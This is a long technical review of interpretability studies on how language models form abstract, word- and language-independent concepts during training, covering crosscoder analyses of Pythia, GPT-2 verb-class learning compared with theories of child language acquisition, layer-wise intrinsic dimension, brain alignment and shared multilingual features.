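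In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained one sparse autoencoder on the final checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and applied it to 25 checkpoints. They used exam questions in 57 subjects and a harder set in 14 categories as inputs. Fewer than 3% of the labelled concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 19.4 percentage points at step 5,000, fell by 31.8 points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps and exceeded 99% by the end of training. Features for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy were active earlier than those for history, biology, chemistry and business.

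This design can't distinguish a missing concept from one whose direction has changed. The final checkpoint's dictionary detects a concept only if its direction is close to where it ends up after training, and Ge and colleagues found that directions rotate. The high share at the end is also partly due to training the dictionary on that checkpoint. The order in which subjects appear is even less reliable. Features for physics were slightly active from the first training steps, before the model could have learned any physics, and the best match for history was a feature labelled "Social Dynamics and Influence". The study agrees with the crosscoder results that few of the final features exist before step 1,000, but its dates for particular subjects are unreliable.

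### A statistical phase and a feature phase

Ge and colleagues propose that the model learns coarse statistics before it learns features, which would explain why the loss falls so fast before step 1,000 even if few features form by then. They compared Pythia's predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and of token pairs in a sample of text. Both differences shrank quickly, and the training loss approached the lowest value that a model could reach if it knew only those frequencies. This is what the distributional simplicity bias predicts, and it fits the U-shaped loss curves that Belrose and colleagues found in Pythia during the same period.

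Ge and colleagues also measured how the features share space. Each feature's dimensionality is its squared length divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all features' components along its direction. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, while two features of equal length in the same direction have 1/2 each. The total dimensionality of the features fell early in training, rose around the turning point and ended at about 70% of the layer's dimensions in the small model. They interpret this as the initialization features being squeezed together to make room for the emergent ones.

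The statistical phase includes more than statistics of words and word pairs. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the final hidden states (the last layer's activations) of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the verb should be plural although the nearest noun is singular. The probe identified the subject's number almost perfectly by step 512, when the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. They put all prompts that shared a noun in either the training data or the test data, so the probe had to work on nouns it hadn't seen, much as in a CCGP test. A probe on the prompt's tokens alone stayed near chance. The representation of number had therefore begun to detach from particular nouns before most of the emergent features formed in Ge and colleagues' crosscoders.

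The delay between hidden states and outputs arises in the readout, or unembedding matrix, which holds a vector of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its vector with the final hidden state. If the vectors for "is" and "are" don't yet differ along the direction that encodes number, the hidden state's information about number doesn't affect the choice between them. He et al. fitted a crosscoder to these weights rather than to activations, and found that Pythia's readout reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600. Over roughly the same period, probes on the small model's readout weights began to separate 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals.

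One experiment tested whether the readout's speed causes the delay by training small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. With a higher learning rate, the readout developed earlier and the gap between hidden states and outputs closed sooner, while the final losses differed by at most 0.06. The experiment ran each setting once, in models with only 31 million parameters, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

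This makes it harder to interpret the relative indirect effect, which measures how a feature changes the output. At 1 billion tokens, Pythia was only starting the period in which its readout reorganised. A grammatical feature could already have existed in the middle layer but had little effect on the choice of verb. The metric therefore shows when a feature becomes useful for the output, which may be after it forms.

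Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked for an earlier sign that a model is learning a concept. They took the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to a layer's activations, which is the direction in which a small change to the activations would affect the loss most. They then measured how much of the gradient's squared length lies in the directions that a probe uses to read the concept.

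For example, 16 random directions in a layer with 2,048 dimensions capture 1/128 of the squared length on average. If a concept's 16 directions capture 1/16, they capture eight times as much, or three doublings. The same probe trained on random word labels might give two doublings, because probes can partly memorise words. Wang and colleagues subtract this control and call the result Concept Energy, which here is 3 − 2 = 1.

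Across 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, Concept Energy usually reached its first peak before the probe's accuracy rose most steeply. Of the 12 concepts tested, which included parts of speech and named entities, this was true for 11 in the 410-million-parameter model and 9 in the 1-billion-parameter one. But the order depends on which point in Concept Energy is compared with the rise in accuracy. The counts fell to 8 and 7 when the highest peak was used instead of the first, and to 4 in each model when the comparison used the point at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated.

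About 45% of the layers' curves had several peaks, so the loss can remain sensitive to a concept's directions long after a probe can read it. Wang and colleagues caution that Concept Energy doesn't show whether the model relies on a concept. When they tested subject–verb agreement in the smaller model, Concept Energy peaked at about step 357, close to the steepest rise in the probe's performance, but accuracy on the agreement benchmark rose most steeply at about step 1,400. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that a model can encode subject number well before its outputs depend on it. Neither result requires a sparse dictionary.

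### How far can we trust the dictionaries?

He and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learn partly different features. Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders with three seeds and reported average reconstruction quality, but they don't compare the features across seeds. Their tables suggest that such differences could matter. In the crosscoder for the 1 and 4 billion token checkpoints, a feature for regular plural nouns that refer to groups of people belongs entirely to the earlier checkpoint. In the crosscoder that adds the final checkpoint, a feature for plural nouns that mostly describe people has almost no effect at 1 billion tokens. The two features may respond to somewhat different words, but it would be risky to use either one to date when a feature for such nouns first appears.

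Claims about large groups of features are safer than claims about individual ones. Ge and colleagues repeated their analysis on two more Pythia models with different starting weights, on a GPT-2 model, on different text and with half as many checkpoints. Emergent features began to form at around step 1,000 in every case. He and colleagues fitted 21 dictionaries to Pythia's readout, and the reorganisation fell in the same window in 20 of them and in a neighbouring window in the other. These repeats support the timing of the overall change, but they don't test whether particular features would reappear.

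A dictionary can also split one concept into several features. Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to long stretches of repeated text, each active in a different period of training. Someone who looked at only one of them would conclude that the model had learned the concept and then lost it. A larger dictionary split the concept into even more features. In their study, such splitting was rare and mostly affected features that are active very often. Still, some of the features in the agreement study that seem to exist only at 4 or 286 billion tokens could be pieces of one lasting concept, which weakens the evidence that the model keeps replacing its features after accuracy levels off.

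One way to avoid fitting a dictionary afterwards is to train a network whose own units are sparse. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff et al., 2026) does this with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions, by adding a ReLU to the final layer and widening it to 55,296 units, of which fewer than 1% are active for a typical input. The sparse model classified images with an average accuracy of 75.6%, against 75.1% for an ordinary model, but was slightly worse at matching images with captions. The paper uses these units to study how concepts shared by images and text emerge and change. Each unit keeps its place in the layer throughout training, so researchers don't have to match features between checkpoints, although a unit's meaning can still change. Features in an ordinary network may develop differently from those in a sparse one.

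Crosscoders are least reliable for the earliest checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues measured how much a model's loss rises when the crosscoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. In their comparison of three Pythia checkpoints, the increase was 0.03 at 1 billion tokens and 0.54 at 286 billion. An early model already has a high loss, so bad reconstructions can raise it only a little, and the smaller increase doesn't necessarily mean that the early fit was better. They also report that early features are generally harder to interpret.

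Features found near the start of training may not reflect learning, since dictionaries can find features even in random networks. The share of features that seem to fade also depends on which checkpoints are included. In He and colleagues' dictionary for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, 24% of the readout features peaked early and then decayed, but the share fell to 0.02% when they left out the checkpoints before step 256. We should therefore be cautious about claims that models discard many early features. The match between early predictions and word frequencies doesn't depend on a dictionary, because Ge and colleagues measured it from the model's outputs.

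The labels are the weakest part of the evidence for growing abstraction, because they describe only the inputs that activate a feature most. Sawmya and colleagues wrote each label from ten examples and tested it on ten more, and a label could pass with one false alarm. The agreement study labels one Pythia feature as a detector of the word ending "-ists" in one table and of plural nouns ending in "-ists" in another. The first label describes a word fragment and the second a narrow grammatical class. Whether such a feature counts as abstract depends on its weaker activations, which the top examples leave out. A better test would be to list many plural nouns with different endings and check which activate it.

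Ge and colleagues' rules for previous-token and induction features leave less room for interpretation, because a program can check them against the text. For example, a feature counted as a previous-token feature only if the same word made up at least 80% of the tokens just before its strongest activations, while the tokens that activated it varied. The finding that previous-token features usually form before induction features is therefore more secure than the general trend from word endings to grammatical classes. But it concerns how models use earlier words in a passage, so it gives little evidence about when they learn classes such as "plural noun".

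## Do language models learn the general class or the single word first?

In Bayazit and colleagues' study of Pythia, features for word endings and single words mattered earlier in training than features for whole classes of nouns. Linguists disagree about whether children learn language in that order. The exemplar-first account holds that children store phrases they have heard and generalise from them later. The abstraction-first account holds that they form general classes early and use them to learn individual words. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, asked which account better describes how GPT-2 learns verbs. They found that the model distinguished classes of verbs at least as early as it distinguished verbs within a class, which seems to contradict the order of the features in Pythia.

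### Two accounts of how children learn verbs

The abstraction-first account draws on evidence that children can go beyond the words they know. Naigles (1990) reported that young children can understand a sentence with an unfamiliar verb from its structure alone. A child who hears "the duck is blicking the rabbit" can infer from the positions of the nouns that the duck is doing something to the rabbit. Children also apply patterns to words that don't take them, as in "you can't happy me" (Bowerman, 1982). A child is unlikely to have copied this from an adult, so it seems to come from a general pattern for saying that someone makes another person feel or do something.

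The exemplar-first account draws on findings by Tomasello, Lieven and others that young children often use a verb only with the nouns and in the sentence structures they have heard it with. Children also take a long time to learn even basic properties such as word order. On this view, abstractions emerge gradually, through repetition or analogy between stored phrases.

The evidence that children use verbs narrowly comes from their own speech, while Naigles tested what they understand, and a child may understand a general pattern before using it freely. In *CALaMo*, Pannitto and Herbelot (2023) describe Pinker's 1984 assumption that children's grammar is nearly the same as adults' and that the visible differences come from performance. An exemplar theorist can reply that a child who says "you can't happy me" has already stored enough phrases to generalise from. The accounts therefore differ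 mainly over whether the general class or the single word comes first, which is much easier to observe in a network with saved checkpoints than in a child.

Pannitto and Herbelot studied an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, as it learned to predict text one character at a time from CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of conversations with children. They generated text from seven snapshots of the network and compared general patterns, such as "determiner + noun", with partly or wholly filled-in versions, such as "the dog". They represented each pattern as a vector of counts of what occurred with it in the same sentence. If "the dog" is the only determiner and noun combination the network writes, the two patterns have identical contexts and the distance between their vectors is 0. Once the network also writes "the cat", the vectors move apart, which suggests that it uses the general pattern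 independently of "the dog".

The patterns that changed most moved apart by 0.12 to 0.2 on average between the first and last snapshots. The distance could also grow just because the network's text became more varied. Pannitto and Herbelot call the experiments exploratory, and they did not compare when a general pattern and its individual phrases first appeared.

### Verb classes in GPT-2

Jian and Manning made that comparison with GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The research centre Stanford CRFM (2021) had trained five copies from different random starting weights, each for 400,000 steps on web text. Jian and Manning reported results from 450 checkpoints of one copy and confirmed the pattern in three copies.

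They chose four classes of verb and collected sentences from Wikipedia text that contained them.

| Class | Verbs | Sentences | Words before the prediction | Nouns that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dative, such as "give" | 35 | 1,841 | "to the" | recipients |
| Motion, such as "go" | 36 | 1,942 | "to the" | destinations |
| Reciprocal, such as "talk" | 16 | 465 | "with the" | partners |
| Spray-load, such as "spray" | 16 | 404 | "with the" | substances |

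They cut each sentence off after "to the" or "with the" and recorded the probability GPT-2 gave to every possible next token. For each verb, they averaged these probabilities over all its sentences. They compared dative verbs only with motion verbs, and reciprocal verbs only with spray-load verbs. The verbs in each comparison share a preposition, so the preposition can't explain any difference between them.

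To compare two verbs, they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their averaged predictions. If a and b are the probabilities that a token receives after each verb, and m is the average of a and b, the divergence is

D = ½ Σ a log(a/m) + ½ Σ b log(b/m)

where each sum runs over all tokens. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 if they have no tokens in common.

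Suppose the only possible next words are "family" and "airport", and a model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after "give", 0.7 and 0.3 after "sell", and 0.2 and 0.8 after "go". The divergence is about 0.01 between "give" and "sell" and about 0.28 between "give" and "go". An untrained model would make nearly the same prediction after every verb, so all the divergences would be close to 0.

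Jian and Manning measured item-specific learning as the average divergence between a verb and the other verbs in its class. If it rises, the model has learned something about "give" that doesn't apply equally to "sell". For class learning, they tested whether each verb's divergences from verbs in the other class tended to rank higher than its divergences from verbs in its own class, then calculated the share of verbs that passed at p < 0.001.

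For dative and motion verbs, differences between the classes appeared 50 steps before differences within them. The two classes were already clearly separate by step 300, when verbs within each class began to diverge. For reciprocal and spray-load verbs, both kinds of difference appeared at the same time.

The difference between classes peaked at about step 3,000 for dative and motion verbs and step 1,000 for the other two. Verbs within a class kept diverging until the end of training. GPT-2 therefore seems to have first learned roughly what kind of noun follows each class of verb, and then learned how individual verbs differ over hundreds of thousands of steps.

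Jian and Manning also tracked four individual nouns that the finished model often predicts, "public" and "family" after dative verbs and "airport" and "scene" after motion verbs. The probability of "family" rose and fell similarly across the dative verbs for longer than across the motion verbs. Verb-specific changes for a typical noun came later, which agrees with the divergence results.

### How large is the lead?

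The evidence that single verbs did not come first is stronger than the evidence that classes did. The models were trained with Stanford's *Mistral* library (unrelated to Mistral 7B), and according to its documentation, checkpoints are 50 steps apart between steps 100 and 2,000. The classes' 50-step lead is only one checkpoint interval, so the true lead could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 100 steps.

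The two measures also differ in sensitivity. The class test uses only the ranking of the divergences, so it can detect tiny differences if they are consistent, whereas the within-class average has to rise visibly above its starting level. This could make class learning appear earlier than it was. But the reciprocal and spray-load classes have fewer than half as many verbs, so the test has less data there and may have missed class learning that came first.

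It is also unclear whether the verbs caused the early differences. The sentences are natural text, so those with motion verbs probably mention more places, and those with dative verbs usually have an object between the verb and "to". A model could predict "airport" from the topic of a sentence before it had learned anything about the verb. This is plausible because Michaelov and colleagues found that a word's similarity in meaning to the preceding words influences predictions from very early in training. Jian and Manning could test this by swapping verbs within otherwise similar sentences, such as "They walked to the" and "They explained it to the", though even these differ because only the second verb needs an object.

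### A learner that only counts

An exemplar-first learner might also show early class differences if verbs of the same class appear in similar contexts in the training text. To test this, Jian and Manning built a baseline that only counts the tokens occurring with each verb, within a ten-token window in the relevant sentence structure, leaving out common words such as "the". As a proxy for training time, they gave it increasing amounts of GPT-2's training text, up to about 60 million tokens, and calculated the same divergences.

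The counter behaved differently from GPT-2. With little data, dative verbs diverged because each had occurred with different words. With more data, their counts overlapped and they became similar again. Only then did verbs differ more between classes than within them.

Part of the early rise in the counter's divergence is probably due to smoothing, so we should be cautious about interpreting the shape of its curve. Jian and Manning added half an occurrence to every count, a standard way to avoid zeros. If the counts cover GPT-2's whole vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this adds about 25,000 imaginary occurrences per verb, which makes all verbs look alike until the real counts outweigh them. The later order, in which class differences emerge only once dative verbs converge, is harder to explain by smoothing.

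A sentence with "give" changes only the counter's record for "give", but in a network such as GPT-2 it changes weights that also process "sell" and "grant". Sentences with any of the 35 dative verbs therefore consistently reinforce what those verbs have in common, while only sentences with "bequeath" reinforce its peculiarities. Similarly, in Yang and colleagues' theory of linear networks, a component grows faster if it is stronger in the inputs and targets. This is a plausible reason for GPT-2 to learn classes first, but nobody has shown that it is the cause.

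The counting baseline also rules out only one kind of exemplar learner. Unlike the counter, a child who stores phrases and compares them by similarity could treat "sell" like "give" after hearing each a few times.

### Transitivity and relative clauses

In a second experiment, Jian and Manning tested two syntactic patterns rather than kinds of noun. The first was transitivity, or whether a verb needs an object. They used 1,000 pairs of sentence beginnings such as "The truck hadn't astounded" and "The truck hadn't fallen". A model that has learned the difference should predict an object after "astounded" but not after "fallen".

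The second was the relative clause. In "The person that they sold the land to", no noun should follow "to" because the person is the recipient, whereas "The person thinks that they sold the land to" needs a noun next. Jian and Manning made 824 pairs of this kind with dative verbs and 288 with reciprocal verbs. Unlike with transitivity, the verb is the same in both versions, so the model has to use words further back.

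For all these patterns, class differences appeared as soon as the model began to treat the two sentences in a pair differently, so it learned neither single verbs nor classes first.

GPT-2 did not learn relative clauses for all verbs at once. Jian and Manning counted a verb's learning as starting when its average divergence rose to at least 0.01 above its level in the first 30 steps and stayed there. The median start was step 950 for reciprocal verbs and step 1,900 for dative verbs. A general rule for relative clauses would apply to both classes. At this stage, GPT-2 generalised beyond single words but less broadly than that rule.

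Jian and Manning traced an apparent case of very early syntax to the word "thinks", which occurred in every sentence without a relative clause. The model had separated the two kinds of sentence near the start of training, long before it treated them differently in the right way. When Jian and Manning varied the verb, using nine in all, including "believes" and "claims", the early spike in separation disappeared. Single words in the context can create an apparent class difference early in training, which is a reason to take the concern about topic words in the first experiment seriously.

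Across three runs, GPT-2 learned transitivity before step 100, verb classes after step 100 and relative clauses after step 1,000. This order fits theories that children need to learn simple structures before complex ones, but Jian and Manning point out that it could also reflect how often each construction occurs. In 2023, Evanson and colleagues found a similar order, though the abilities developed gradually and in parallel.

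The study covers one small architecture, one language and a few constructions, mostly involving verbs. It also addresses only one sense of abstraction, generality. The model's outputs don't show whether the network represents "recipient" with the same direction after "give" and after "sell".

### Does this contradict the features found in Pythia?

The two results would not conflict if they described different periods of training. GPT-2 small has a context length of 1,024 tokens, and Jian and Manning give a batch size of 32, so each step covers about 33,000 tokens. Step 300 would then come after about 10 million tokens, whereas the first Pythia checkpoint in Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoder study comes after 128 million.

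However, the batch size is doubtful. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, used the same Stanford library and give its default for GPT-2 small as 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. An example log in Stanford NLP's *Training* guide also works out to 512 sequences per update, in a run planned to last 400,000 steps. Stanford NLP's *Configuration* guide does use a batch size of 32, but for a demonstration with a smaller model. None of these documents describes the released models, but together they make 512 more likely.

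| Event in GPT-2 | Step | Tokens seen, batch of 32 | Tokens seen, batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dative and motion verbs separate | 300 | 10 million | 157 million |
| Relative clauses begin, reciprocal verbs | 950 | 31 million | 498 million |
| Relative clauses begin, dative verbs | 1,900 | 62 million | 1 billion |
| Dative–motion difference peaks | 3,000 | 98 million | 1.6 billion |

With a batch size of 32, everything in the table happened before the period the crosscoder study covers, but with a batch size of 512, it all happened between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, when Pythia's most important features changed from word endings to classes of noun.

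Training can also reasonably be measured in steps, since a network changes only when its weights are updated. By that measure, the windows overlap whatever the batch size. Pythia's 128 million tokens correspond to about step 64 and its 4 billion to about step 2,000. The learning rate complicates both measures. In the Stanford log it rises over the first 4,000 steps, so at step 300 it would have reached only 7.5% of its maximum. Timing alone probably can't reconcile the two findings.

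Jian and Manning's results and the crosscoder results could still both be right, because the two methods measure different things. Suppose a model has one feature for words ending in "-ans" and another for words ending in "-ists", and both make "are" more likely than "is". The model would make similar predictions after "Americans" and "scientists", so Jian and Manning's method would detect a class. A crosscoder would find two features for word endings and none for plural nouns.

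Pythia's hidden representations may not have been specific to words at first, either. At about 1 billion tokens, when features for endings were among the most important for agreement, He and colleagues' probe could already predict from the final hidden states whether a subject was singular or plural, even for unfamiliar nouns. A probe combines information that a crosscoder splits into separate features, so the appearance of ending features before class features may partly reflect how the crosscoder divides the activations.

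The two studies also tested different grammar. One concerned whether a subject is singular or plural, and the other concerned which nouns a verb expects. A better comparison would use one model and one set of sentences. GPT-2's checkpoints suit this better than Pythia's, which jump from step 256 to 512 and then to 1,000. A crosscoder for GPT-2's first 3,000 steps could show whether the model has a general feature for dative verbs by step 300, or only separate features for "give", "sell" and "grant". In Pythia, most of the features Ge and colleagues tracked began to form at around step 1,000. If GPT-2 is similar, the classes appeared in its outputs before most of the features a crosscoder would find began to form.

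### Classes made of examples

Some researchers reject the choice between the two accounts. In 2023, Misra and Kim tested how BERT, an older language model, handles invented words, and in 2025 Yi Yang, Yiming Wang and Jiahong Yuan studied a speech model. Jian and Manning describe both studies as taking a middle position, in which exemplars encode the abstractions.

If "give", "sell" and "grant" have nearby vectors, any later weight that responds to one of them will respond in much the same way to the others. A new verb whose vector lands among them would immediately behave like a dative verb. The network would need no separate feature for dative verbs, because their nearby positions would define the class. This resembles the tight cluster that Bernardi and colleagues distinguish from a shared direction.

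Jian and Manning object that both studies looked only at fully trained models. Huang and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model's ability to memorise changes during training, so its final state may not reveal how it learned. This is a fair objection to any claim about the order of learning. But Jian and Manning's own evidence can't rule out the middle position, because verbs with nearby vectors would produce the same early class differences in the outputs. Their counting baseline doesn't rule it out either, since it doesn't share information between similar verbs.

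The question matters to linguists because some cite language models as evidence that exemplars are enough to learn language. Ambridge argues that models with so many parameters could in principle learn language by memorising examples. Jian and Manning reply that whether they do so is an empirical question, and GPT-2's early predictions don't look like those of a learner that memorises first. The results don't support innate grammar either, because GPT-2 started from random weights and learned its verb classes from text, whereas Pinker proposed that children are born with links between a noun's position and its role.

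## In which layers do features stop depending on a particular word or language?

Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoders read only the middle layer of each model, so they show when a feature appears during training but not in which layer. Most studies that compare the layers of fully trained models find that early layers reflect particular tokens, middle layers hold the meaning shared by different wordings and languages, and late layers return to particular tokens to predict the next one. The evidence is strongest for the late layers, and studies disagree about the early ones.

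A transformer keeps a vector for every token in the text, and each layer adds to these vectors using information from earlier tokens. Only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text, and the model predicts the next token from it, so many of these studies measure only that vector.

### One question in three languages

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers rewrote the model's activations as sparse features and traced which features raised or suppressed which others.

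The French word for "opposite", "contraire", is split into several tokens. The model combines them and activates features for oppositeness that also respond in English and Chinese. Features in the first few layers detect the language of the text. In later layers, the features for oppositeness and smallness activate features for largeness, and features specific to French turn these into a French word.

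The researchers tested this account by suppressing the features for opposites and adding synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. They had to raise the synonym features to about six times their normal strength, so the experiment shows that these features can work in all three languages, but not how much the model normally relies on them. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, only 20 were active on all three prompts, and only 10 had enough influence to appear in the diagrams for all three.

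To see how general this was, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If 100 features are active in the English version and 100 in the French, and 40 are shared, the overlap is 40/160, or 25%. They measured the same overlap between unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

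The overlap in features between languages was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. English still had a special role, because the features for largeness acted more directly on English words than on words in the other languages. Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

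### Words fade and then return

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) trained small probes on every layer of five language models, including versions of Llama, Pythia and OPT. Each model had about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. Two of the probing tasks tested surface properties of a sentence (its length and whether it contained a particular word). The others tested its grammar and meaning, for example whether it described two events in a plausible order.

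Accuracy on the surface tasks fell sharply in the early to middle layers, while accuracy on grammar and meaning rose to about its highest level and mostly stayed there until the end. Accuracy at detecting particular words tended to recover in the later layers, probably because the model was preparing to output a word.

The results show that the last token's vector holds less information about which words came before and more about what they mean together. The drop in word detection doesn't show that the model has discarded the words, because the probes read only that vector, and later layers can still read the earlier tokens' own vectors.

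### Counting a layer's dimensions

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found that these changes coincide with a peak in intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways a layer's representations vary. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but two numbers specify any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. Similarly, a layer's vectors may have 4,096 entries but lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions.

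We can estimate this dimension from how quickly a point's neighbours accumulate with distance. In d dimensions, doubling the volume around a point requires a radius 2^(1/d) times as large, so the distance to the point's 20th nearest neighbour should be about 2 times the distance to its 10th along a line, 1.41 times on a sheet and 1.035 times in 20 dimensions. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues measured such ratios for 10,000 text snippets at a time and calculated which dimension made them most likely. They checked several neighbourhood sizes, because noise distorts the ratios at short distances and curvature does so at long ones.

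*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated dimension rises and then falls across layers in six small models, peaking at only about 19 to 22, although the layers have 768 to 2,048 units.

In four of the five larger models, the peak in dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to 23, and OPT's accuracy on grammar and meaning also levelled off later. Untrained models had no peak, and the dimension stayed low when trained models processed shuffled text, so the peak depends on both learning and word order. Snippets that were near neighbours at the peak tended not to be neighbours in the first layer, but the same snippets tended to be neighbours in different models' peak layers.

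Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak marks the first full abstract analysis of the input. Models whose peak began earlier also predicted text better. The rank correlation between the peak's starting point and prediction error was 0.65, but it was calculated from only 15 data points from five models.

High dimension alone is not a sign of abstraction. The average representations of red and blue squares and circles lie in a plane if the layer has one direction for shape and one for colour, but they span three dimensions if it stores each combination separately, like a lookup table. For a fixed set of concepts, the more abstract layout therefore has the lower dimension. The peak in dimension can reflect abstraction only if the layer is adding new properties, such as who did what to whom. The probe results suggest that it is.

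Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, ran a more controlled test on six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They compared sentences such as "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" with versions that had "that" in place of "and". This changes only one word but nests one clause inside another. The two kinds of sentence had similar dimensions in the early layers. In most models, the dimensions separated at or just before the layer where the dimension of ordinary text peaked, and the nested sentences had the higher dimension from then on.

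Their other comparisons fit this pattern less well. Sentences with a clause in the middle, such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting", had a higher dimension than simpler versions until about the peak, after which the difference vanished or reversed. For sentences with an ambiguous clause, the difference was small and had no clear relation to the peak. The complex sentences were also less predictable to the models in every comparison, so some of the difference in dimension may be due to how unusual they were.

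### Two phases in brain recordings

In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) used brain scans of three people who each listened to 20 hours of podcasts. For every layer of a language model, they fitted a linear map from that layer's activations to activity at each point in the brain. The middle layers predicted brain activity best, and layers with a higher intrinsic dimension tended to predict it better.

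In the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, the match with the brain peaked at layer 17, where the error in predicting the next token also began to fall steeply. Cheng and Antonello interpret this as a switch from abstraction to prediction. The switch was more gradual in Pythia, where the peaks in dimension and in brain match settled at layer 13 only over the course of training.

In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) added three speech models and recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine people. They tested whether models match the brain because both predict the next word. If so, the layers that predict the next token best should also match the brain best. But the match peaked 40 to 70% of the way through the layers, while prediction kept improving until the last layer.

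One statistical model used both a layer's intrinsic dimension and its next-token error to predict how well the layer matched brain activity. In the scans, a one standard deviation increase in dimension went with a 0.63 standard deviation increase in brain match, and next-token error had almost no effect. In the electrode data, dimension had about four times the effect of next-token error. Training models to predict brain activity also raised their intrinsic dimension and the amount of semantic information in their layers.

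This is good evidence against the prediction account, but weaker evidence that abstraction explains the match. A linear map can fit brain activity better if it has more independent features to combine, whether or not those features are abstract. Also, in one of the speech models, layers with a higher dimension didn't match the scans better. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) found that the match between image captions and activity in the visual parts of the brain peaks after the high-dimensional phase.

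### Where languages share features

Translations offer a more direct test of detachment from particular words, because they keep the meaning and change most of the tokens.

*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compared models trained on different amounts of translated text in Finnish and English. In all of them, the representations of a sentence and its translation became much more similar between layers 4 and 6, stayed similar through the middle layers, and diverged sharply after layer 22. The share of neurons classed as language-agnostic peaked at close to 60% in layers 14 and 15. More translated text didn't noticeably change that share, so models don't seem to need many translations to learn what languages have in common.

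Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied the middle layer of two models: Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. They trained linear probes for properties such as number, gender and tense in each language, then found the 32 sparse features that most influenced each probe. Two languages' lists for the same property shared up to about 21 features, or 50% of the distinct features in the two lists combined. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

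When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that appeared in the lists of at least two languages, the probes' average accuracy in Llama fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the quarter of those features that mattered in the most languages brought it to 64%, so a small set of widely shared features accounts for most of what the probes use. Adjusting such features also changed the model's translations, so the model itself uses some of them. But they trained their sparse autoencoders on mostly English text, which may leave out features specific to other languages and make sharing look more common than it is.

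The type of concept and the pair of languages matter too. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) looked at features that respond to toxic text in two Qwen models and found the most overlap between languages in the middle layers. Some language pairs overlapped far less than others. The overlap was somewhat greater in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Anthropic also found that overlap increased with model size.

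*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found that they formed shared representations even when no language dominated. This is evidence against the explanation that the sharing comes from models translating everything into their dominant language, usually English. Adjusting a few features in the final layers could also change the output language, which suggests that much of the language-specific processing happens there.

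Two other studies found the most agreement between languages in early layers, not middle ones. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) measured how closely the similarities between colours in one language match those in another. Agreement was highest in the earliest layers and fell to between 0.29 and 0.56 by the last, depending on the model family. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict how difficult a problem is. Probes on shallow layers transferred best to other languages, while probes on deeper layers did better within one language.

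The colour result may not contradict the feature studies, because it is based on patterns of similarity, and two languages can arrange their colours in the same pattern while using different directions for them. "Red" could be closer to "orange" than to "blue" in both English and French without any feature that responds to both "red" and "rouge". This explanation doesn't work for the difficulty probes, because a linear probe transfers only if the languages use similar directions. Models may be able to estimate difficulty early, from cues that many languages share. In all of these layer-by-layer comparisons, the languages diverge again towards the end.

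### Shared directions across models and images

If a representation doesn't depend on particular words, different descriptions of the same thing should also lead to it. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. LLaMA3-70B got 80% right after one worked example and 89% after 24.

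With one example in the prompt, the pattern of similarities between the model's representations of different concepts had a correlation of 0.80 with the pattern for 120 examples. With 24 examples, the correlation was 0.97. Among 67 language models, those that did well on the task had similar patterns, while the weak models' patterns varied from model to model.

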